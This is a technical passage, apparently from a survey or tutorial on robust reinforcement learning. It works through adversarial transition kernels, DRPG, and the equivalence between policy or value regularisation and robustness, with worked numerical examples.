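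The guarantees require a lot of computation. The outer loop needs a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best worst-case return, so halving the error takes 16 times as many. The inner loop needs a number of steps proportional to S³A/((1−γ)⁶ ε_t²), and for a convex set each step involves solving a quadratic optimisation problem. The tolerance ε_t shrinks geometrically, so the bound on inner steps grows geometrically, doubling about every seven policy updates at γ = 0.95. These are upper bounds, and actual runs can be much faster.

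*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) improves the inner loop with transition mirror ascent, which measures the size of each step with a more general distance, such as the KL divergence. With the KL divergence, each step multiplies the probability of s' by exp(−η(r + γv(s'))), where η is the step size, and then adjusts the probabilities to satisfy the constraints. If η grows fast enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The tolerance schedule then adds only about M inner steps per policy update, where M is the largest possible ratio between how often a policy visits a state and how often episodes start there.

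As the step size goes to infinity, each update in the inner loop moves straight to the kernel that is worst for the current values. EWoK's convergence theorem uses this same loop, so repeated worst-kernel updates are the limiting case of gradient search.

The convergence guarantee for the new outer loop is less reliable. Its theorem requires each policy step size to be at least M/(1−γ) times the previous one, which is a factor of 20 or more at γ = 0.95. Steps that large soon make the policy switch almost entirely to whichever action looks best under the current kernel. In the two-action example from the first section, the best policy plays the first action with probability 0.73 and guarantees 0.85. We can run the KL version of the algorithm on this example by hand, starting from equal probabilities with a step size of 1 that grows tenfold each time. The first update reaches a policy that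 guarantees about 0.80. After that, the policy jumps between the two pure actions, each of which guarantees almost nothing, and never gets closer to 0.85. Under the theorem, this gap should vanish, so we shouldn't rely on the theorem's rate for s-rectangular sets. DRPG avoids these jumps by using small constant steps.

### Kernels with fewer parameters

Both papers would be limited to small problems if the inner loop had to adjust every entry of the kernel. DRPG therefore comes with a parameterised kernel, which in this notation is

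P(s'|s,a) ∝ P̄(s'|s,a) exp( θ·φ(s') / κ_sa )

Here φ(s') is a short list of features of the next state, θ is a vector of weights, and κ_sa is a temperature. This kernel has the same form as the worst kernel of a KL ball, with θ·φ(s') in place of −v(s'). The adversary searches over values of θ and κ_sa within a set distance of a central estimate, instead of over S²A probabilities.

Each state-action pair still has its own temperature κ_sa, so the 2024 paper replaces κ_sa with a weighted sum of state-action features. The number of parameters then doesn't depend on the number of states. For continuous states, the paper proposes a mixture of normal distributions whose means depend on the state and action. The adversary shifts the means within a ball and the mixture weights within confidence intervals. Unlike the exponential form, the normal mixture can produce next states that the nominal kernel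 never produces.

When the same parameters θ apply in every state, the adversary can no longer choose each transition independently, so the uncertainty set is generally not rectangular. This is closer to a modelling error such as a wrong friction coefficient, which affects many states at once, but the guarantee of finding the worst kernel no longer applies.

When exact gradients take too much computation, the adversary can estimate them from episodes. It runs the current policy under the current parameterised kernel, then changes the kernel's parameters to make transitions followed by low returns more likely. Wang and colleagues expect this to converge only to a local optimum under standard conditions, and warn that the estimates can have high variance. Unlike EWoK and total-variation resampling, this method also needs a simulator that accepts a modified kernel.

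The 2023 experiments are small. On 50 random MDPs of each of three sizes, DRPG's objective converges to the value that robust value iteration, a standard method, already finds. On an inventory problem, where a retailer must order stock without knowing the exact demand distribution, DRPG with the parameterised kernel reaches a much lower worst-case cost than ordinary policy gradient. This result is better evidence for the parameterised version, but it covers only one task.

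### Training a second agent to choose the dynamics

One can also train the adversary by reinforcement learning instead of computing a gradient from a formula. Lerrel Pinto and coauthors popularised this in 2017 under the name robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Their adversary applied forces to a simulated robot and received the negative of the robot's reward, and training alternated between the two agents. The forces change where the robot ends up, so the adversary in effect chooses the transition kernel, but only from those that the forces allowed by the designer can produce.

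In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the adversary chooses the dynamics directly. Each month, the policy decides whether to give a simulated patient with metastatic prostate cancer the drug abiraterone. The drug suppresses sensitive cancer cells, which otherwise compete with resistant ones, so continuous treatment eventually lets the resistant cells take over. The policy observes only a blood marker of tumour size and earns a reward of 1 for each month without progression, up to 65 months.

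The tumour model has two uncertain parameters, which set how strongly sensitive cells hold back resistant ones and how fast both grow. Xie and colleagues draw 32 pairs of multipliers for these parameters, which gives 32 kernels for each patient. Each month, the simulator uses the adversary's choice among the 32 with probability ρ and a uniformly random one otherwise, so at ρ = 0 the kernel is always chosen at random.

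The adversary is a neural network of the same design as the policy. It takes as input the blood marker, the previous treatment decision, the time and its own previous choice, and outputs a probability for each of the 32 kernels. It chooses before it sees the month's treatment decision, as in an s-rectangular set. The adversary gets four updates for every policy update, and each network stays unchanged while the other trains. The extra updates serve the same purpose as DRPG's inner loop, but without a checkable tolerance.

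In the cancer model, the adversary can only pick among 32 kernels, each a plausible tumour, so the damage it does depends on the treatment. Wang and colleagues study an adversary without this restriction, which controls the next state with a fixed probability and can pick any state. They show that the robust problem is then an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor. The adversary always picks the lowest-value state, which lowers every action's value by the same amount, so the agent learns nothing about which actions are fragile.

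The table gives the average number of months without progression for 1,000 simulated patients. The robust policies were trained with different values of ρ, and the evaluation trains a new adversary against each policy.

| Evaluation | Ordinary RL | Robust, trained at ρ = 0.1 | Robust, trained at ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal model | 50.35 | 48.13 | 48.45 |
| 32 training kernels, ρ = 0 | 45.74 | 53.45 | 53.07 |
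| 32 training kernels, ρ = 1 | 17.46 | 23.38 | 25.08 |
| 32 new kernels, ρ = 0 | 47.26 | 54.80 | 53.66 |
| 32 new kernels, ρ = 1 | 17.44 | 19.48 | 20.13 |

Robust training loses about two months in the nominal model and gains roughly six to eight on the training kernels. The gain exceeds seven months even at ρ = 0, where the evaluation has no adversary, which suggests that much of it comes from training on varied tumours. Xie and colleagues don't report a policy trained at ρ = 0, so we can't cleanly separate this effect from the adversary's. The best evidence that the adversary itself helps is that training at ρ = 0.5 instead of 0.1 adds 1.7 months under the harshest evaluation.

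On new kernels at ρ = 1, that difference shrinks to 0.65 months, and the gain over ordinary RL shrinks to less than three months. Each method was trained only three times, and the ordinary RL policies range from 14.87 to 21.53 months on the training kernels at ρ = 1. The evaluation adversary is also a trained network, so a policy's true worst case may be lower than any of these figures.

### Weighting models of the dynamics

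The adversary can also use dynamics models learned from data. A common way to represent uncertainty is to train several networks to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ elsewhere. The adversary can then give more weight to the models in which the current policy does badly.

Kim and Sreenath's Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization uses the temperature network described earlier to make bad next states more likely within a model, and a weighting of this kind to make bad models more likely.

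The mathematics is the same as for next states. Suppose the simulator draws one model per episode, and J_i is the policy's return in model i. The average return is linear in the models' weights, so if the adversary must stay within a KL ball around equal weights, the worst weights are proportional to exp(−J_i/κ). For four models with returns of 100, 90, 80 and 40 and κ = 40, the worst weights are 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.53, and the average return falls from 77.5 under equal weights to 62.6.

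This adversary only has to estimate one return per model, however many states there are. Because the same model is used for the whole episode, its errors are also consistent from state to state, which a rectangular set can't ensure. But the adversary can't find a failure that none of the models predicts. If all the models learned from the same unrepresentative data, reweighting them won't help.

Robust Regularized Policy Iteration, also from 2026, starts from the same max-min problem over dynamics but replaces it with a surrogate that includes a KL penalty. To see why a penalty helps, consider the usual form, in which the agent maximises

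Σ_a π(a|s) q(s,a) − λ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) )

Here q(s,a) is the value of an action under the adversary's dynamics, π_ref is a reference policy such as the previous one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/λ), so finding the agent's policy no longer needs a search.

The penalty also makes the agent's policy change less when the adversary switches to a different kernel. For example, if two actions have worst-case values of 10 and 8, equal reference probabilities and λ = 2, the agent plays the first action with probability 0.73. If a new worst kernel swaps the two values, this probability falls to 0.27, whereas an unregularised agent would go from always playing the first action to never playing it.

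Such a method combines the two approaches, because the adversarial dynamics change the next states and the KL term changes the policy update. Derman and colleagues showed that a penalty on the policy alone doesn't protect against changed transitions, so that protection has to come from the adversarial dynamics. The KL penalty makes the resulting problem easier to solve.

### What each method has to estimate

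The methods differ most in what they must get right about the adversary, and in which failures they can reach.

| Method | Input | What it estimates | Next states it can produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EWoK | Several draws per step | A distribution over the drawn states | Only those the simulator produces |
| Total-variation resampling | One stream of transitions | Two thresholds and a probability per state-action pair | Those the simulator produces, plus the lowest-value state |
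| DRPG with a full table | The nominal kernel and the set | Every transition probability | Any that the set allows |
| Parameterised kernels | Features and an adjustable kernel | A parameter vector | Depends on the form of the kernel |
| Trained adversary | A simulator with adjustable dynamics | The weights of a neural network | Those the adjustments allow |
| Model weighting | Several dynamics models | One weight per model | Those that some model predicts |

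A threshold is the easiest of these to estimate reliably, because it depends only on how often values exceed it, and it has the strongest guarantee. A parameter vector or a set of model weights scales better and can keep errors consistent across states, but someone has to choose the features or models first. If those can't represent the real disturbance, even a perfect estimate of the worst kernel among those they can represent is little help in predicting how a policy will perform in deployment.

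## Penalising the policy: protection against changed rewards

A policy regulariser is a penalty Ω that depends only on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, written π_s. The agent subtracts it at every step, so the value of a policy satisfies

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) v(s') ] − λ Ω(π_s)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The most common choice is negative Shannon entropy, Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. Subtracting it pays the agent for acting randomly. Researchers call this maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, works this way.

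Such penalties were originally used to help exploration and optimisation, rather than to protect against an uncertainty set. An entropy bonus keeps an agent exploring, so that it doesn't settle on one action too early and stop learning about the others. A KL penalty towards the previous policy steadies training by limiting how far one update can move the policy. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, also cite evidence that entropy smooths the optimisation landscape. Practitioners noticed that the resulting policies often coped well with disturbances before anyone had proved what they were robust to.

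### Why an uncertain reward acts as a penalty

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) analyses the case where the transitions are known but an adversary can change the rewards. In each state s, the adversary can add a vector x to the rewards, with one entry per action. It picks x from a set R_s, independently in each state.

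For a fixed policy, the robust value is the largest v that satisfies, in every state and for every x in R_s,

v(s) ≤ Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + x(a) + γ Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) v(s') ]

This holds for every x exactly when it holds for the worst one. Only one term on the right contains x, so the adversary's problem reduces to

min over x in R_s of Σ_a π(a|s) x(a) = − σ_s(−π_s)

Here σ_s is the support function of R_s, which takes a vector y and returns the largest value of Σ_a x(a) y(a) over the set. The constraint now has the ordinary Bellman update on the right, minus σ_s(−π_s). The largest v that satisfies it is the value of the same policy in a regularised MDP with the penalty Ω(π_s) = σ_s(−π_s) and λ = 1. Because the penalty doesn't contain v, the update is still a contraction with factor γ, and the agent can evaluate a policy as quickly as in an ordinary MDP. (The 2023 version by Derman and colleagues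 repairs a mistake in the proof of the first step, which doesn't affect the result.)

### A ball of rewards and two actions

If R_s contains every x of Euclidean length at most α, the worst x points in the opposite direction to the policy's probability vector π_s. The penalty is then α‖π_s‖, where ‖π_s‖ is the length of that vector. With two actions, this length is 1 for a deterministic policy and √½, or about 0.71, for a policy that gives both actions equal probability.

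Take a single decision between actions worth 10 and 9, with α = 2:

| Probability of the better action | Nominal value | Length of π_s | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.707 | 8.09 |
| 0.69 | 9.69 | 0.756 | 8.18 |

The even split beats the deterministic policy, and the best policy lies between them. Against the best policy, the adversary lowers the two rewards by 1.82 and 0.82, which brings both to 8.18. Randomising helps because the adversary has one budget for both actions, so lowering one reward further leaves less for lowering the other. If α is at most 1, the gap between the two rewards, the agent should always play the better action.

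The penalty also depends on the shape of the set. For a general norm, Derman and colleagues show that the penalty uses the dual norm of π_s. If the adversary can change each action's reward separately by up to α, the dual norm is the sum of the action probabilities, which is always 1. Every policy then gets the same penalty α, so regularisation has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

### The reward sets implied by entropy

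We can also use the theorem in reverse, starting from a familiar penalty and looking for a set that produces it. Derman and colleagues do this with a separate interval for each action. The table gives their intervals for λ = 1 and the lowest changes they allow for a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. In the KL row, the reference policy d chooses each action with probability 0.5.

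| Penalty | Allowed change to the reward of action a | Lowest changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative Shannon entropy | At least ln(1/π(a)) | 0.31 and 1.31 |
| KL divergence from a reference policy d | At least ln(d(a)/π(a)) | −0.38 and 0.62 |
| Negative Tsallis entropy, ½(Σπ(a)² − 1) | At least (1 − π(a))/2 | 0.13 and 0.37 |

The intervals have no upper limit, but the adversary always picks the lower end. Averaging the lower ends under the policy gives minus the penalty. With Shannon entropy, for example, the average of ln(1/π(a)) is the entropy.

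These sets depend on the policy, which seems odd when they are meant to describe what the designer doesn't know. With fixed intervals, the adversary would always choose the same lower ends, so the penalty would be linear in the action probabilities. Training would then amount to using one altered reward function, for which some deterministic policy is optimal. Entropy is nonlinear in the probabilities, so the intervals have to change with the policy to reproduce it.

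All the reward changes in the Shannon row are increases, so the set excludes the training reward, and the regularised value can't be a guarantee about it. For example, when two actions are worth 10 and 9, the maximum-entropy optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. Its regularised value is 10.31, which is more than either action is worth.

### Dual accounts of the same penalty

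Husain and colleagues reach reward robustness by a different route. They treat the occupancy measure over states and actions as the variable, so that the expected return is linear and the regularised objective is concave. Any well-behaved concave function is the minimum of a family of linear functions, and each linear function corresponds to some reward r'. The regularised problem therefore equals

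min over r' of [ best return under r' + price of r' ]

For Soft Actor-Critic, the adversary's penalty for changing the reward from r to r' is found by averaging exp((r − r')/λ) − 1 over the actions in each state, taking the largest of these averages across states, and multiplying it by λ. The penalty grows exponentially as the adversary lowers a reward.

Their worst-case reward has the form r'(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) V(s') for some function V of the state. Their proof shows that every policy earns the same return under such a reward. The regularised policy is therefore optimal for it, as they stress, but so is every other policy. The worst-case reward doesn't single out the robust policy, just as a fixed worst kernel didn't in the two-action example of the first section.

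This account has the advantage of covering any concave objective, including several forms of imitation learning. It also links a Tsallis penalty on the occupancy measure to the squared-error loss in Q-learning. Husain and colleagues also trained Soft Actor-Critic on distorted rewards and tested it on the true ones. On a pendulum task and a simulated running robot, some entropy regularisation worked better than none, but too much made performance worse. The distortions were random increases to low rewards, so the experiments test one kind of misspecification and not the worst case.

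Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into an explicit set. Write Δ(a) for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a. For a KL penalty towards a reference policy π₀, the adversary can choose any Δ with

Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp( Δ(a)/λ ) ≤ 1

Unchanged rewards give exactly 1, so the training reward is in the set. To lower one action's reward, the adversary has to raise another's. Its best choice is to lower each action's reward by Δ(a) = λ ln( π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ), which is largest for the actions that the policy favours most relative to the reference. With actions worth 10 and 9, λ = 1 and an even reference, the adversary lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both actions are then worth 9.62, so the agent is indifferent between them. The regularised value is also 9.62, which now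 makes sense as a guarantee because it is below the policy's nominal value of 9.73.

A KL penalty towards the uniform policy differs from negative Shannon entropy only by a constant, the logarithm of the number of actions, so both penalties select the same policy. But the constant affects the interpretation. Brekelmans and colleagues use it to explain why earlier plots suggested that maximum-entropy policies aren't robust to their own training reward and that more regularisation makes them less robust. With the KL form, a larger λ enlarges the set of reward changes the policy is protected against and lowers the guaranteed value, as one would expect.

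Their KL set also contains the interval set of Derman and colleagues, because if Δ(a) is at most ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) for every action, the sum above is at most Σ_a π(a) = 1. The KL set depends only on the reference policy and λ, not on π. A KL penalty is therefore the support function of a fixed set, provided the set can couple the actions within a state. The dependence on the policy in the table comes from giving each action its own interval.

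Derman and colleagues object that duality over occupancy measures, as in Husain and colleagues, doesn't lead to a regularised Bellman update that an algorithm can run. They also object that the larger sets of Brekelmans and colleagues could make approximate solvers too conservative. The second objection is weaker, since both sets have the same worst case and exact solutions agree. A more important difference is that a designer who knows roughly how wrong the reward might be can use the theorem of Derman and colleagues to derive a penalty, while the dual accounts explain what an already chosen penalty protects against.

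### What a policy penalty does for changed transitions

When the kernel changes, the adversary's gain depends on the values of the next states, so an exact penalty must involve the value function. A policy penalty could still give partial protection, which Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

They consider episodes of T steps with positive rewards and no discounting. The agent doesn't train on the reward r that it cares about. It trains on a pessimistic version,

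r̄(s,a) = (1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(s,a)

where H(s,a) is the entropy of the next state under the nominal kernel. The uncertainty set contains every kernel P for which

E[ Σ_t ln Σ_a,s' P̄(s'|s_t,a) / P(s'|s_t,a) ] ≤ ε

with the expectation taken over the states s_t that the policy visits under P̄. The ratio is large when P makes a nominal transition rare. An adversary in this set can therefore add transitions that the simulator never produces but can't remove any that it does produce, which is the reverse of the KL ball behind EWoK. Because the constraint is on an average, the adversary can also spend its whole budget on a few states.

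The proof first converts a change of kernel into a change of reward. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the return under P is at least the nominal average of Σ_t ln(P/P̄) plus the logarithm of the total reward. The first term acts like an adversarial reward, and the earlier duality limits how low it can go. Following these steps through gives

return under P ≥ exp( J_ent + ln T − ε )

where J_ent is the maximum-entropy objective on the nominal kernel with reward r̄ and λ = 1.

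Eysenbach and Levine state the bound without −ε and include the entropy bonus in the return on the left. A one-step example with a reward of 1, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states shows that the term is necessary. Without −ε, the right side is exp(2 ln 2) = 4, while the left side is 1.69 under every kernel. The inequality could then hold only if the uncertainty set were empty. Because ε is a constant, the correction doesn't change the main claim that maximising entropy with the reward r̄ maximises a lower bound on the return under every kernel in the set.

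The correction does weaken their advice on how to increase robustness. They show that ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy and conclude that a larger entropy coefficient enlarges the set. But a larger ε also lowers the guarantee.

### How loose the bound is

Suppose each of four actions leads to three equally likely next states, every step pays a reward of 1, and an episode lasts ten steps, so the return is always 10. The set contains no kernel, not even the nominal one, unless ε is at least 10 ln 12. At that ε, if the policy's entropy is ln 2 in each state, half the maximum, the bound guarantees a return of only 10/2¹⁰, or about 0.01. The guarantee reaches 10 only if the policy picks all four actions with equal probability.

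Uneven rewards loosen the bound further. Apart from the entropy terms, the bound is T times the geometric mean of the rewards, so it guarantees almost nothing for a task that gives almost no reward until the final step. Protection against changed transitions matters most in sparse-reward tasks like the corridor in the first section.

Derman and colleagues call the duality "weak" and object that it applies only to specific uncertainty sets. The entropy coefficient, which the user sets, and the policy together determine the uncertainty set, so a designer who knows that friction could be off by 10% cannot specify this directly. Derman and colleagues also point out that the analysis treats uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions separately, so it is unclear whether the protection holds when both change at once.

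Eysenbach and Levine concede much of this. They say maximum-entropy methods may not be robust to the more common KL sets, and that r̄ is hard to compute unless the noise is about the same everywhere, in which case the entropy term is a constant. They defend the method for its simplicity, since it needs no adversary and many people already use it.

For rewards, their earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), partly answers the complaint about choice. For any set of rewards, there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy policy is also the robust policy for that set. The proof takes a robust policy π* and sets r(s,a) = ln π*(a|s). Finding that reward requires solving the robust problem, so this saves no work at first, though the paper suggests that the computation could be spread over later uses.

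### What the maximum-entropy experiments found

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Eysenbach and Levine compared Soft Actor-Critic with TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, on simulated robot tasks. In one task, the robot learns to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle is added only at test time. TD3's policy always takes the same route and almost always hits the obstacle. Soft Actor-Critic's maximum-entropy policy uses many routes, some of which still reach the goal.

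Adding random noise to a deterministic policy doesn't give the same protection as training a maximum-entropy policy. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy acts almost deterministically near costly regions and varies its route where there is room. The noisy deterministic policy sometimes gets round a new obstacle, but the same noise also takes it into the costly regions.

The closest test of the worst case is a peg-insertion task in which an optimiser searched for the hole displacement most damaging to each policy. The maximum-entropy policy and the policy it was compared with both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither worked at larger displacements. In another test, which moved a puck in the middle of an episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient coped with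 large shifts. On benchmark tasks with altered masses, training with a large coefficient did at least as well as two purpose-built adversarial methods.

These results support the idea that a policy with several ways to do a task is harder to disrupt, but they don't test the theorem's uncertainty set. The reward experiment has a different weakness. It scores each policy under the reward r − ln π, and the return under that reward is exactly the maximum-entropy objective, so an algorithm trained on that objective should score highest.

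### Reward robustness in 2026

Recent work has turned to which rewards the set should include. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, so it doesn't change how policies rank. A set defined by distance between rewards contains many rewards that differ only by shaping, and a learning adversary can waste its updates moving among them.

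Their method replaces each group of equivalent rewards with one representative, the one with the smallest discrepancy under the measure that defines the set. This leaves the robust value unchanged only if shaping doesn't alter any return, which requires Φ to be zero at the starting state. Their two-action example shows why this condition matters. If each action's reward can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent earns nothing else, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If we shift each pair of rewards so that the second is always 0, the robust policy is to choose the second action. If we instead shift each pair to have mean zero, the robust policy is to choose each action half the time. In the deep-learning version, an extra loss term approximately enforces the condition on Φ.

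Projecting every reward available to the adversary would be slow, so Liu and colleagues project only the training reward and then maximise the regularised return. This gives a lower bound on the robust objective for a general convex penalty, and the bound is exact up to a constant ε for entropy and KL penalties.

Adding the projection to PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, raised average returns under the original reward by 9% to 108% across five simulated-robot benchmarks, two Atari games and a robotic hand task. In a test on a walking robot whose training reward could favour moving backwards, the return improved from −260 to −188, so the projection reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

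The regularised objective has the same best policy before and after the projection, because shaping shifts every return equally. The gains must therefore come from easier learning rather than a more robust objective. None of these tests changed the dynamics, so they give no evidence about protection against changed transitions.

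## Penalising the value: protection against changed transitions

When an adversary changes the transitions, the damage depends on the values of the next states, so an exact penalty must include the value function. For several common uncertainty sets, the penalty has an explicit formula, and subtracting it gives the same target as minimising over every kernel in the set.

### A ball of unrestricted perturbations

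Derman and colleagues extend their argument about rewards to transitions. Write a kernel in the set as P̄ + p, where p is a table of perturbations with one entry for each action and next state. For a fixed policy, p affects the Bellman update in state s only through the term

γ Σ_a Σ_s' π(a|s) p(s'|s,a) v(s')

This is the inner product of p with a second table, whose entries are γ π(a|s) v(s'). If the adversary can choose any p of Euclidean length at most α, it does the most harm by pointing p in the opposite direction to the second table. The term then equals −α times that table's length. Each entry is a factor for the action times a factor for the next state, so the length is γ‖v‖‖π_s‖, and the robust value satisfies

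v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) v(s') ] − γα ‖v‖ ‖π_s‖

The penalty involves both the value and the policy, so Derman and colleagues call the result a twice-regularised, or R², MDP. If the rewards are also uncertain, with radius α_r, the two penalties add up to (α_r + γα‖v‖)‖π_s‖. If the uncertainty is measured in other norms, the penalty uses their dual norms. On a 5-by-5 grid, Derman and colleagues got the same values for the uniform policy with the penalty as with an explicit minimisation. The R² update is only certain to converge if α is small enough.

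In the three-state example, the next states A, B and C have values 10, 5 and 0, and the nominal expected value is 8. With a single action, ‖π_s‖ is 1, and we again leave out the reward and γ. The value vector has length √125 ≈ 11.18, so a radius of 0.438 gives a penalty of 4.90 and a target of 3.10.

The adversary behind this target, however, lowers A's probability from 0.7 to 0.31 and B's from 0.2 to almost zero, and leaves C's at 0.1. These numbers sum to 0.41, so they don't form a transition kernel. The missing 0.59 has the same effect as a jump to a state worth zero, whatever the actual states are worth.

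This makes the penalty depend on where zero happens to lie. Suppose we add a reward of 1 to every step. With γ = 0.99, this adds 100 to every value and doesn't change which transitions are harmful. But ‖v‖ rises to 182, and the penalty rises from 4.90 to about 80. The target becomes 28 even though the worst of the three next states is now worth 100.

### Perturbations that sum to zero

The remedy is to require the perturbations for each state-action pair to sum to zero, so that any probability one next state loses goes to others. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) adds this condition and calls the R² set unrealistic without it.

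If Σ p(s') = 0, we can subtract any constant w from every value without changing Σ p(s')v(s'). Hölder's inequality then gives, for every w,

Σ_s' p(s') v(s') = Σ_s' p(s') ( v(s') − w ) ≥ −β ‖v − w‖_q

where β limits the p-norm of the perturbation and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The tightest bound uses the w that makes ‖v − w‖_q smallest. That smallest distance is the spread sp_q(v), and some perturbation attains the bound. For an sa-rectangular set, the exact robust target is therefore

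r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) v(s') − γβ sp_q(v)

Three choices of norm have simple formulas:

| What β limits | Spread | How to compute it | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the absolute changes | sp_∞ | Half the gap between the highest and lowest values | 5 |
| Euclidean length | sp_2 | Root of the summed squared deviations from the mean | 7.07 |
| Largest single change | sp_1 | Sum of the upper half of the values minus the lower half | 10 |

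The Euclidean spread is √S times the standard deviation of the values, where S is the number of states. It gives every state equal weight, regardless of its probability under P̄.

With a Euclidean radius of 0.438, the penalty is 0.438 × 7.07 = 3.10 and the target is 4.90. The KL ball of radius 0.335 gave the same target, but with a different worst kernel. Here the perturbation is −β(v − w)/sp_2(v), which moves 0.31 from A to C and leaves B unchanged, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.20 and 0.41. In the KL case they were 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373. Adding 100 to every value leaves the spread penalty at 3.10.

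The first row of the table also matches the earlier result from the resampling rule for total-variation balls. A total-variation radius of 0.2 allows absolute changes that sum to 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the target is 6.

### Where the spread penalty overstates the danger

The derivation leaves out the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. Kumar and colleagues instead assume a radius small enough for every kernel in the ball to be valid. In the example, this requires β ≤ 0.12, because state C has a nominal probability of 0.1. At β = 0.438, the ball contains invalid kernels, but the worst-case kernel is valid, so the target is still correct.

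This isn't always so. Suppose a second action leads to B with certainty. The penalty is still 3.10, which gives a target of 5 − 3.10 = 1.90, but the corresponding perturbation would give A a probability of −0.31. The worst valid kernel in the ball moves 0.31 of the probability from B to C, giving an expected value of 3.45. Kumar, Derman and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that practical methods generally ignore the constraint, and that the set may then include "absurd models" and make policies too conservative.

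Forbidden transitions cause a related problem. On a grid where the agent moves one square at a time, no realistic disturbance carries it across the map, but the spread still covers every square. Adding a fourth state worth −5 raises sp_∞ from 5 to 7.5, even for actions that can never lead there. Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this by setting the perturbation to zero for forbidden next states. The spread then covers only the states the agent can reach in one step, so it has to be recomputed for each state.

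Without that restriction, and with the same β for every state-action pair, the update subtracts the same penalty, γβ sp_q(v), everywhere. Let v̄ be the optimal value function of the ordinary MDP. Subtracting γβ sp_q(v̄)/(1−γ) from v̄ in every state solves the penalised equation, because adding a constant to a value function doesn't change its spread. An sa-rectangular spread penalty with a uniform radius therefore lowers the agent's estimate of its return but leaves the best action in every state the same as in the ordinary MDP.

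The penalty affects behaviour only if it differs between actions. It does if the radius is larger where the model is less reliable, or if each state has its own list of allowed next states. It can also differ when episodes end, because the radius is zero once the episode is over, so longer routes accumulate more penalty.

The KL adversary distinguishes between actions without any such help. It can't alter an outcome that is certain, so the action that leads to B keeps its value of 5 and beats the gamble, which is worth 4.90. Under the spread penalty, the gamble is still worth 4.90, but the action that leads to B is worth only 1.90, or 3.45 if we allow only valid kernels, so the gamble is preferred. Two sets that agree exactly on one action can therefore lead to different choices.

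### When the adversary shares a budget across actions

For s-rectangular balls, one budget covers all the actions in a state, and the penalty becomes γβ sp_q(v) ‖π_s‖_q. This is the R² penalty with the spread in place of ‖v‖. The agent can now reduce the penalty by randomising its actions, even if β is the same everywhere.

Kumar and colleagues work out the best policy. Write Q(s,a) for the nominal value of an action and σ for γβ sp_q(v), and let x solve

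Σ_a max( Q(s,a) − x, 0 )ᵖ = σᵖ

Then x is the robust value of the state, which a binary search can find. The agent never takes an action with Q(s,a) below x, and takes each of the others with probability proportional to (Q(s,a) − x)ᵖ⁻¹.

With p = 2, σ = 2 and two actions worth 10 and 9, the solution is x = 8.18, and the agent plays the better action with probability 0.69. A reward ball of radius 2 gave the same policy, since the two penalties have the same form once v is fixed. The agent would never play a third action worth 8, whereas with entropy regularisation at λ = 1 it would play that action 9% of the time.

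### Contamination sets

Norm balls limit the size of the change. A contamination set instead supposes that the nominal kernel is right most of the time, and that the next state can be anything otherwise. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the set of kernels

P = (1−R) P̄ + R q

where q is any distribution over states and R is the weight of the contamination. The worst q puts all its probability on the lowest-value state in the environment. Restated for rewards instead of their costs, the target is

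r(s,a) + γ [ (1−R) Σ_s' P̄(s'|s,a) v(s') + R min_s' v(s') ]

The corresponding penalty is γR times the gap between the nominal expected value and the lowest value. If C is the lowest-value state, putting a weight of 0.387 on it gives an expected value of 0.613 × 8 = 4.90. The worst kernel then has probabilities 0.43, 0.12 and 0.45.

The target is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. Wang and Zou's Q-learning rule moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ(1−R)v(s') + γR min v and needs no more memory than ordinary Q-learning.

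Every kernel in the contamination set is within total-variation distance R of P̄. The total-variation set is therefore larger and gives the adversary more options, so it is the more conservative of the two, although Wang and Zou conclude the opposite. With a radius of 0.387, the total-variation adversary takes probability only from A and lowers the expected value to 4.13. The contamination adversary has to take it from A, B and C in proportion to their probabilities under P̄.

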